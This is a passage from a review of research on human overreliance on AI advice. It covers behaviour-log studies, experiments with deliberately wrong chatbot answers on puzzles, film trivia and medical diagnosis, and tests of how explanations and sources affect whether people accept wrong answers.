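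Welzel and Vincent made sure the suggestions contained no errors, so their study measures influence but cannot measure overreliance. They call what they found "adoption".

They also built a text editor that shows writers this influence. Writers paste in any AI text they consult, and bars beside the draft show in real time how closely the draft matches it. Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One tried to lower the bars, while another concluded, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." The trial had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the bars reduce overreliance.

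### Behaviour logs and planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Chang Liu, Qinyi Zhou and colleagues planted errors in the responses of a chatbot based on GPT-4 and instructed it to defend its errors. The 77 participants, from two universities, had up to 15 minutes for each task. A browser extension logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds.

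| Task | Planted misinformation | How participants could check | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | General knowledge only | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | The article | Share of the 11 errors in the summary |
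| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Web search | Share of the 20 errors in the plan |

In the ranking task, each person completed one scenario with the chatbot and the other without it. Liu and colleagues measured how far each ranking was from the experts' and subtracted the unaided distance from the aided one. They rescaled these differences so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a person's difference was halfway between the smallest and largest in the group, not that the person accepted half of the bad advice. In both scenarios, people did worse with the misleading chatbot than without it.

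The other two scores are easier to interpret, but the length of the summary can distort them. Someone who writes a very short summary will leave out most of the planted errors without having noticed any of them.

After discarding incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 complete logs for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new one every second. A neural network compressed each window into 64 numbers, and a clustering program grouped windows with similar numbers into 154 clusters of similar behaviour. The researchers kept the 54 whose overreliance scores were about the same in the data used to form the clusters and in data held back for testing.

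Overreliance was significantly higher or lower in 18 of the 54 clusters than in the rest of the data. Liu and colleagues then examined typical sequences, compared them with what participants had written about their strategies, and described five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 copy or paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs, without editing | 1–3 a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
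| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not seen | Scrolling through the task page, with pauses, near the start |
| Returning to the reply | Ranking | Going back to the chatbot's reply for each item | Reading the reply, then ranking the items without it |
| Moving and editing | Summary | Fast, rough scrolling and long pastes | Precise cursor movements and small edits |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then typing and deleting a question to the chatbot | Not seen |

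The strength of these links is hard to judge. Liu and colleagues report which clusters had significantly high or low scores, but they do not report correlations, for example between the number of pastes and the number of errors kept. Some patterns rest on few people: nine participants showed the hesitation pattern, and seven repeatedly returned to the reply for each item. Only one pattern appeared in more than one task. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

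The windows are also dependent observations. A 15-minute session yields about 840 overlapping windows of 60 seconds, all with the same final score. Liu and colleagues checked the clusters with t-tests meant for independent observations, although neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds. The number of people is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of windows.

The study's design partly explains the result. The chatbot's travel advice contained planted errors, and the score counted errors in the final plan, so people who pasted more of the advice would tend to have higher error scores even if they read it just as carefully. With a mostly accurate chatbot, the same pasting might have produced good plans.

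Participants who showed the hesitation pattern often suspected a mistake and asked the chatbot about it. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it "and it convinced me". In daily life a follow-up question can be a sensible check, but the study instructed the chatbot to justify its errors and barred participants from using other sources. Even so, the finding shows that a person can question a model at length and still adopt its answer, so active questioning is not proof of independence.

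### What logs can show

Logs show parts of the process that the final text hides. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, recorded every keystroke as 77 college students wrote an essay with ChatGPT available. They calculated two ratios:

human contribution ratio = the student's own words in the final essay / all words in the final essay

human edit ratio = words the student typed or deleted / words typed, deleted or pasted from ChatGPT

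Suppose a student writes 400 words, asks ChatGPT to polish them, deletes the draft and pastes in a 400-word revision. The student's contribution ratio is 0, the same as for someone who pasted in an essay without writing anything, but the edit ratio is 0.67 (800/1,200) instead of 0. Jelson and colleagues found 11 students who had mostly replaced their own drafts in this way and 14 who had pasted nearly everything. Another 37 kept little or no ChatGPT text.

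Borrowed ideas are harder to detect than copied text. One of those 37 students took ideas from ChatGPT's reply and then wrote the essay alone, which counts as independent work under both ratios. Another student started from a ChatGPT draft, adopted its position and made small edits. Based on the ratios, that student was grouped with the balanced "collaborators", but two instructors who replayed the session judged ChatGPT to be the main author.

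Reading time is an equally ambiguous measure of reliance. Participants may spend a long time on a reply because they are checking it carefully, reading slowly or distracted. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had answered the assistant's questions spent about as long reviewing faulty replies as correct ones.

Copying AI text is not by itself evidence of overreliance. Davalos and Zhang (2026) found in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* that writers kept 93% of the characters they had accepted from an AI, while only 14% of the code suggestions that programmers accepted survived intact. These figures measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that programmers can find faults by running the code, while writers have no equivalent test. But the writers had chosen short suggestions and typically paused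 for almost three seconds after accepting one. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that keeping the text may have been the right decision.

Passive use is also not consistently linked to poor results. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 79 students learning web programming with a chatbot. They divided the logs into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge, and classified how actively the student asked for help and used the reply. In 44% of segments the student was passive in both, for instance by pasting the instructions into the chatbot and its code into the editor. Students with more of these segments did not score measurably lower on the final test. Scores were lower among students who more often asked specific questions but used the replies passively. The average score was 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences to appear.

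Even a strong correlation would not show that a behaviour causes errors. Liu and colleagues list time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise as other possible explanations for their patterns. A novice may both paste whole paragraphs and miss the mistakes in them because they don't know the subject. Blocking the paste command would then change the log without helping the novice recognise a wrong admission price. To find out whether pasting itself causes errors, researchers would have to randomly assign people to interfaces that make it easy or hard, and then count the errors that remain.

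## Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

As well as randomising the interface, researchers can randomly assign people to see a correct AI answer, a planted error or no AI. If the groups' accuracy then differs by more than chance would produce, the AI's answers caused the difference.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants. They used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

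Each participant typed answers to seven puzzles in a survey that included an optional chat window with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the obvious but wrong answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the correct answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no assistant. The other 238 opened the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't open it.

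The 80% figure overstates the harm the assistant did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, so some participants who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points relative to the comparison group across all puzzles, but people opened the assistant on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant had no effect on the rest, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points (14.3/0.528) on the puzzles where people saw the wrong answer. This suggests that about a third of the wrong answers they followed (27 of every 80) replaced an answer they would have got right, and that they would probably have got the others wrong anyway.

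The assistant also corrected more answers than it made wrong. With right and wrong advice equally common, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 points more than people without it. The difference in confidence was larger. After the test, people with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not measurably less confident, which suggests many of them did not notice how unreliable it was.

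### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the assistant on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no limit. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%.

People with a time limit followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without one. When people with a time limit rejected a wrong answer, they usually still made an error. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments, 6% of the cases in which these people consulted a wrong assistant ended with a correct answer, and 14% ended with a different error. Some of that 14% may be people running out of time, which Shaw and Nave scored as an error.

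The researchers conclude that a correct assistant protects people against time pressure, but the evidence is mixed. Among people who opened the assistant at least twice, accuracy with correct advice fell only from 80% to 71% under the time limit, but these people had chosen to use it and may differ from the others in other ways. Correct advice raised accuracy with or without a time limit, but in the pooled data for all participants, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on puzzles without AI and on puzzles with correct AI.

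The third experiment tested whether paying people for correct answers would make them more careful. Of 450 online participants, 238 received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither rewards nor feedback.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Wrong answers followed, when consulted |
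|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

With rewards and feedback, people followed far fewer wrong answers. They also followed slightly more correct ones (92%, up from 88%), so they became better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious of every answer.

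However, the rewarded group also did much better without any AI. Compared with answering without AI, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the unrewarded group (42.4 − 30.7) and about 19 in the rewarded group (64.2 − 45.5). Each person answered only one puzzle without AI, so these estimates are too uncertain to show that the drop was larger in the rewarded group, but there is no sign that it was smaller. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles generally, without removing the harm from wrong advice.

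The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Immediate feedback showed participants that the assistant was often wrong, but people seldom get such feedback when they use a chatbot in daily life.

### Cognitive surrender and a third system of thought

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole task.

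Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave argue that this division assumes all thinking happens inside the brain. They add a System 3, "artificial cognition", for reasoning that happens in a machine and can supplement or replace the other two. In cognitive surrender, System 3 supplies the answer without System 2 getting involved.

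Shaw and Nave's scoring, like other scoring based on final answers, does not measure scrutiny directly. When someone consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, following it counted as surrender (73% of cases across the three experiments) and rejecting it for the correct answer counted as offloading (20%). In the other 7%, people rejected the advice but still answered wrongly. Someone who thought hard about the bat and ball, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as surrendering.

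The two-system account can also explain the results. The person reads a fluent answer, notices nothing wrong with it, and so sees no reason to deliberate. As this account would lead us to expect, Shaw and Nave found that accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the advice, that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted wrong advice better, and that rewards made people check more.

The researchers designed the third experiment partly to tell the two accounts apart. They reasoned that if people defer because of a rule of thumb that AI is usually right, feedback that exposes its errors should weaken the deference. With feedback and rewards together, people rejected wrong answers about twice as often. Some deference remained, but each participant saw at most a handful of wrong answers, which may be too few to overturn a habit formed over years of using chatbots.

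The evidence for a third system would be stronger if an answer from an AI affected people differently from the same answer in a textbook or from a colleague. Shaw and Nave did not compare sources, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that did. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced accuracy by similar amounts. This suggests that people take an AI's advice much as they take anyone else's. If so, "System 3" is a convenient name for where an answer came from, and the data can be explained without a new kind of thinking.

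### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The main outcome was whether people declined to answer when they were unsure, which Shaw and Nave did not measure.

The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Little text on the internet mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

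In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to reply to about 10% of requests. The later experiments instead used one of three stored replies to each question, chosen at random. In the last experiment, a reply appeared automatically beside every question. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

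| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
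| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They answered more questions than people without AI but got only about a third as many right when no money was at stake. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

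People who had the stored replies scored close to what copying alone would produce. Two of the 18 replies match the researchers' answer key, which accepts "green" for the turtle and "white" for the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The reply about the uniform also wrongly adds dark blue trim. A person who copied every reply would average 11% correct if the coders accepted both, or just under 6% if they accepted only the turtle. Without money at stake, these participants averaged between 7% and 11%.

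Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the second experiment. Without money at stake, it averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. The second figure is about two and a half times the first, although the abstract describes it as nearly double. With money at stake, the average rose to 38 for people without AI and barely changed, to 74, for people with it.

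The researchers had predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed any sign of this weakening. Money made people with AI somewhat more cautious. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the second experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third. Their accuracy rose by about 6 or 7 points in each experiment. In the last two experiments they also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less than people without AI.

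In the second experiment, people who had money at stake and wrong advice from an AI got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong. Under these rules, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This is true if reliance is judged by its outcomes. But participants had little reason to expect a chatbot to be so bad at film details. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle, but they often got the others right. Someone used to those models could reasonably have expected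 a good answer, and their reliance might count as appropriate under the strategy-graded definition.

The effect of money is harder to reconcile with this defence. People with money at stake did better than others who saw the same stored replies, so at least some of them had doubts or knowledge that they could act on when they had a financial reason to. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability.

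In these experiments, payment alone raised accuracy under wrong advice by less than the 15 points Shaw and Nave found when they combined payment with feedback. The feedback may have caused much of the increase in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but the questions and payments also differed.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested how well 44 physicians in Pakistan handled language-model errors in their own field. The trial ran between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output.

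Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although they were free to ignore the recommendations.

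Three doctors scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 85%, and those whose advice included errors averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76%. If these averages cover all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss on those three would be about 28 points.

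The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Good advice may have raised the comparison group's scores. The choice of comparison matters in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where accuracy with wrong advice was 39.5 points lower than with correct advice but only 14 points lower than without AI. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the harm in the trial, but as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

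*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) has a better baseline. In this simulation, 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with GPT-4o playing the patient. In 140 of them, chosen at random, a diagnostic assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, each with a short reason. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o and is a product of Medsys AI, with which one of the authors is affiliated.

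The researchers did not plant errors, because the assistant made enough of its own. They had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). The assistant also ran in the other 120 consultations, hidden from the doctors, so Cusacovich and colleagues could count how often a doctor reached its wrong diagnosis without its help.

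When doctors saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the apparent overreliance may therefore have been coincidence, with the same symptoms misleading both the doctor and the software. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to 37, so the effect could be large or absent. The trial in Pakistan gives stronger evidence that wrong advice harms doctors' diagnoses, because its result is much more precise.

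Despite these errors, doctors did better with the assistant overall. After adjustment, they listed the correct diagnosis among their three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. When Cusacovich and colleagues counted only the doctor's first diagnosis, the gain was 9 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

### The role of experience

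The best-known evidence that experience helps comes from a study that predates language models. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. According to Sánchez, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the experts were wrong more often than right.

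*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. It is less clear whether this holds for doctors who use language models. The 13 doctors in Madrid had a median of six years in practice, and Cusacovich and colleagues compared them by ability, measured by their scores without AI, instead of by years of experience.

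The least accurate quarter of the doctors gained about 35 points from the assistant. The most accurate quarter lost 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Similarly, doctors gained 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lost 8 on the easiest. It seems plausible that weaker doctors have more to gain from an assistant and that doctors have more to lose from it on easy cases.

But the study probably exaggerates both patterns. A doctor who had bad luck in the unassisted consultations would land in the lowest group and then seem to improve with AI, even if the AI didn't help. The same applies to a case that happened to go badly without AI. Each doctor handled only between 5 and 13 unassisted cases, so luck could matter a lot. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses for later studies. The results also measure the assistant's overall benefit and don't show whether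 better doctors were better at rejecting its errors.

### How far the experiments resemble ordinary use

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an everyday tool. It gave wrong answers to about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and almost all of the film questions, in three of the six cases for one group of physicians in Pakistan, and in 38% of the consultations in Madrid. All but the film experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform.

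A high error rate could make people more suspicious than usual, but only if they notice it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment received no feedback, and their confidence did not fall measurably as the number of wrong answers rose. Those in the third experiment who received feedback followed fewer wrong answers. Participants who learn about errors during an experiment may therefore be more careful than ordinary users, who usually encounter an error only after a long run of good answers.

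The stakes were also low. The film experiments paid participants a base fee of 30 pence, and no real patient depended on any of the diagnoses. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on automation when they were accountable for their accuracy, and their own results with financial incentives suggest the same. The experiments may therefore overstate overreliance in serious work. But serious work often has to be done quickly, and Shaw and Nave's participants seldom corrected a wrong answer when they were hurried.

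Some of the experiments did not allow participants to look the answer up, which is the most obvious defence against wrong advice. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use other aids, and Cusacovich and colleagues told doctors the same. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people consulted anything else. The physicians in Pakistan had their usual reference sources, but the wrong advice still lowered their scores. People also do not always use the sources they have, as the invented football match in Birmingham shows.

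Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a radiologist can easily check a flagged area of an image by looking at it, while a doctor checking a language model's diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning as someone starting from scratch. Reference books would help less with the second kind of check. If this is right, letting people consult other sources would prevent many errors about opening times and football fixtures but fewer errors about diagnoses.

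### Whether deferring is rational

The high error rates also revive Fok and Weld's objection to grading reliance by outcome. They argue that someone who defers to a more accurate AI will accept some of its errors and may still be acting sensibly. Shaw and Nave themselves grant that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning on complex written cases, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. On cases like these, a physician who adopted the model's reasoning would typically score higher than one working without it, even after accepting some of its mistakes.

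Human review can make such a system less accurate. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they consulted and 7.3% of the correct ones. Suppose people rejected other systems' answers at the same rates and, to be optimistic, found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong one.

| AI answers that are wrong, per 100 | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Effect on accuracy |
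|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.1 | 3.7 | +6.4 points |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.8 | −1.8 points |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7.2 | −6.7 points |

Scepticism helps these participants only when the assistant's error rate is above about 27%. Below that, they would do better to accept every answer. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can therefore make scepticism look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

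Studies suggest that doctors sometimes reject advice they should take. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 reached a median score of 76%, far below the model's own. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. It names distrust of algorithms as one reason, and says this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts.

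The usual reply to the objection is that rarer errors are harder to spot. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research on automation showing that people scrutinise a system less as they trust it more. If so, the 7.3% and 20.2% in the calculation would both change with the error rate. Someone who has seen 50 good answers in a row may stop reading carefully, reject almost nothing, and so accept the next wrong answer.

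This reply is plausible, but it does not refute the objection. Suppose people catch 20% of errors when half of the answers are wrong, and none when 2% are wrong. They would accept 40 wrong answers per 100 from the poor system and only 2 from the good one, so they would be much better off with the good system despite being worse at catching its errors. The reply is a stronger argument against the idea that a human reviewer makes a good system safe. If reviewers stop noticing errors once errors are rare, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the last 2% may find that they catch very few, and some of the errors they miss could be fatal.

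The case for deferring also depends on how the person and the AI compare on the question at hand. Cases where the person knows something the AI does not, such as how a patient looked on the previous visit, may not be visible in average performance. In Madrid, the assistant appeared to help most on the hardest cases and to do harm on the easiest, where the doctors needed little help. A doctor who could tell which cases were hard would do better by deferring only on those than by always or never deferring.

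None of these experiments tested how closely people check answers as errors become rarer. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they do not know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the AI were usually right. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to assistants that are wrong 50%, 10% or 2% of the time and comparing the share of errors each group accepts.

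A study with a low error rate would be expensive. At an error rate of 50%, a participant who answers seven questions sees three or four wrong answers. At 2%, only about one participant in seven sees any, and the researchers would need 25 times as many people to observe the same number of errors. They could instead follow a smaller group through hundreds of questions over several weeks, which would also let participants build up trust as they do in ordinary use.

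## Experiments that vary how the answer is presented

Researchers can also keep an AI's answer the same and change what surrounds it, such as an explanation, a link or a friendly greeting. If they assign the versions at random, any difference in how often people follow the answer must come from the presentation, unless it is small enough to be chance.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a small study to find features of answers worth testing. In June 2024, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, wrong in 13 and missing in one. People ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers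 and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence averaged 6.15 when they had followed a wrong answer and 5.97 when they had followed a right one.

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as ones that asked for a step-by-step explanation or told ChatGPT it was wrong. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19. Checking sources seemed more useful than the prompts. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice lie on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking a source.

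The preregistered experiment that followed had 308 online participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and saw one reply to each question from a fictitious system called Theta. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

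| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy with half of Theta's answers right | Accuracy if 90% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes people would follow right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

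Without sources, explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points, lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and gave the highest accuracy in the experiment. But if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, people would do better with both sources and an explanation, because correct answers would be common enough to outweigh the extra overreliance the explanation causes.

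When Theta gave a bare answer, people followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer was often the one people already found plausible. The experiment used the one-stage form, and some of the 78% who gave Theta's wrong answer would have given it without Theta.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask Theta, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation.

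### Unopened links and contradictory explanations

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in only 26% of the cases where Theta offered them. Although the links were real and generally accurate, people who opened one when Theta was wrong gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not.

People chose whether to click, so the gap between 37% and 24% may partly reflect differences between those who click and those who don't. Clicking may not explain the whole benefit of sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, people were right 19.5% of the time, about 5 points less than people who had links but didn't click. That difference accounts for a little under half of the total improvement on wrong answers. It could be due to chance, or seeing the web addresses may have been enough to make some people think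 again.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put Brazil's share at roughly half. People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so those questions may have been easier to get right.

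A later experiment with Theta removed this doubt. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned consistent and contradictory replies to 604 people. Agreement was 85% with consistent replies and 62% with contradictory ones. However, these figures combine agreement with right and wrong answers. A contradictory reply must contain an error, but its answer may still be correct, and someone who rejects a correct answer because of the contradiction has moved from overreliance to underreliance.

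### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose a reason why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer easy enough to be worth doing.

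Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, and checking always leads to the right answer. If each right answer earns 50 cents, checking gains an average of 10 cents per answer, and many people will make some effort for that. At one cent per right answer, the average gain is only a fifth of a cent, so accepting every answer makes sense unless checking is nearly effortless.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how explanations affect overreliance by giving people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted route to the AI's suggested exit, and the route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and did not reduce overreliance in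 mazes of any size. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Many of the results with Theta fit this account. A paragraph about Brazil is little help to someone who doesn't know the population figures, and such explanations did not reduce overreliance. Anyone who reads carefully can see a contradiction, and participants followed wrong answers less often when they came with one. Opening a link took time but did not increase participants' flat $3.75 payment, and most participants opened none.

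Other results fit less well. Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about 5 points without sources and 9 points with them. Lower effort cannot explain the rise, because accepting an answer without an explanation was already effortless. The written directions in the maze experiments also had no such effect. Some of Theta's users apparently took an explanation as a sign of quality, since 28 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave none. Surprisingly, 70% of people followed a wrong answer whose explanation contradicted it, even though a rough division was enough to expose the error about Brazil.

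The account could still hold if reading closely enough to notice a contradiction takes effort, as it may. But without a separate measure of effort, almost any result could be reconciled with the account in this way. In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated how much explanations were worth to people in money, and the value was higher for explanations that were easy to follow and for harder mazes. Kim and colleagues had no comparable measure for Theta's explanations.

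### Confidence, subject and politeness

A phrase such as "I'm certain" tells people how sure the model sounds but, unlike an explanation or a link, gives them nothing to check. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such phrases affect reliance, using a trivia game that hid the AI's answer. Players saw a question, such as the capital of Estonia, and the start of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the unseen answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look it up later, which scored nothing. The points did not affect their pay.

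The conference version of *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers nine studies with 450 participants. The figures below come from the 2024 version, which describes three experiments with 50 people each.

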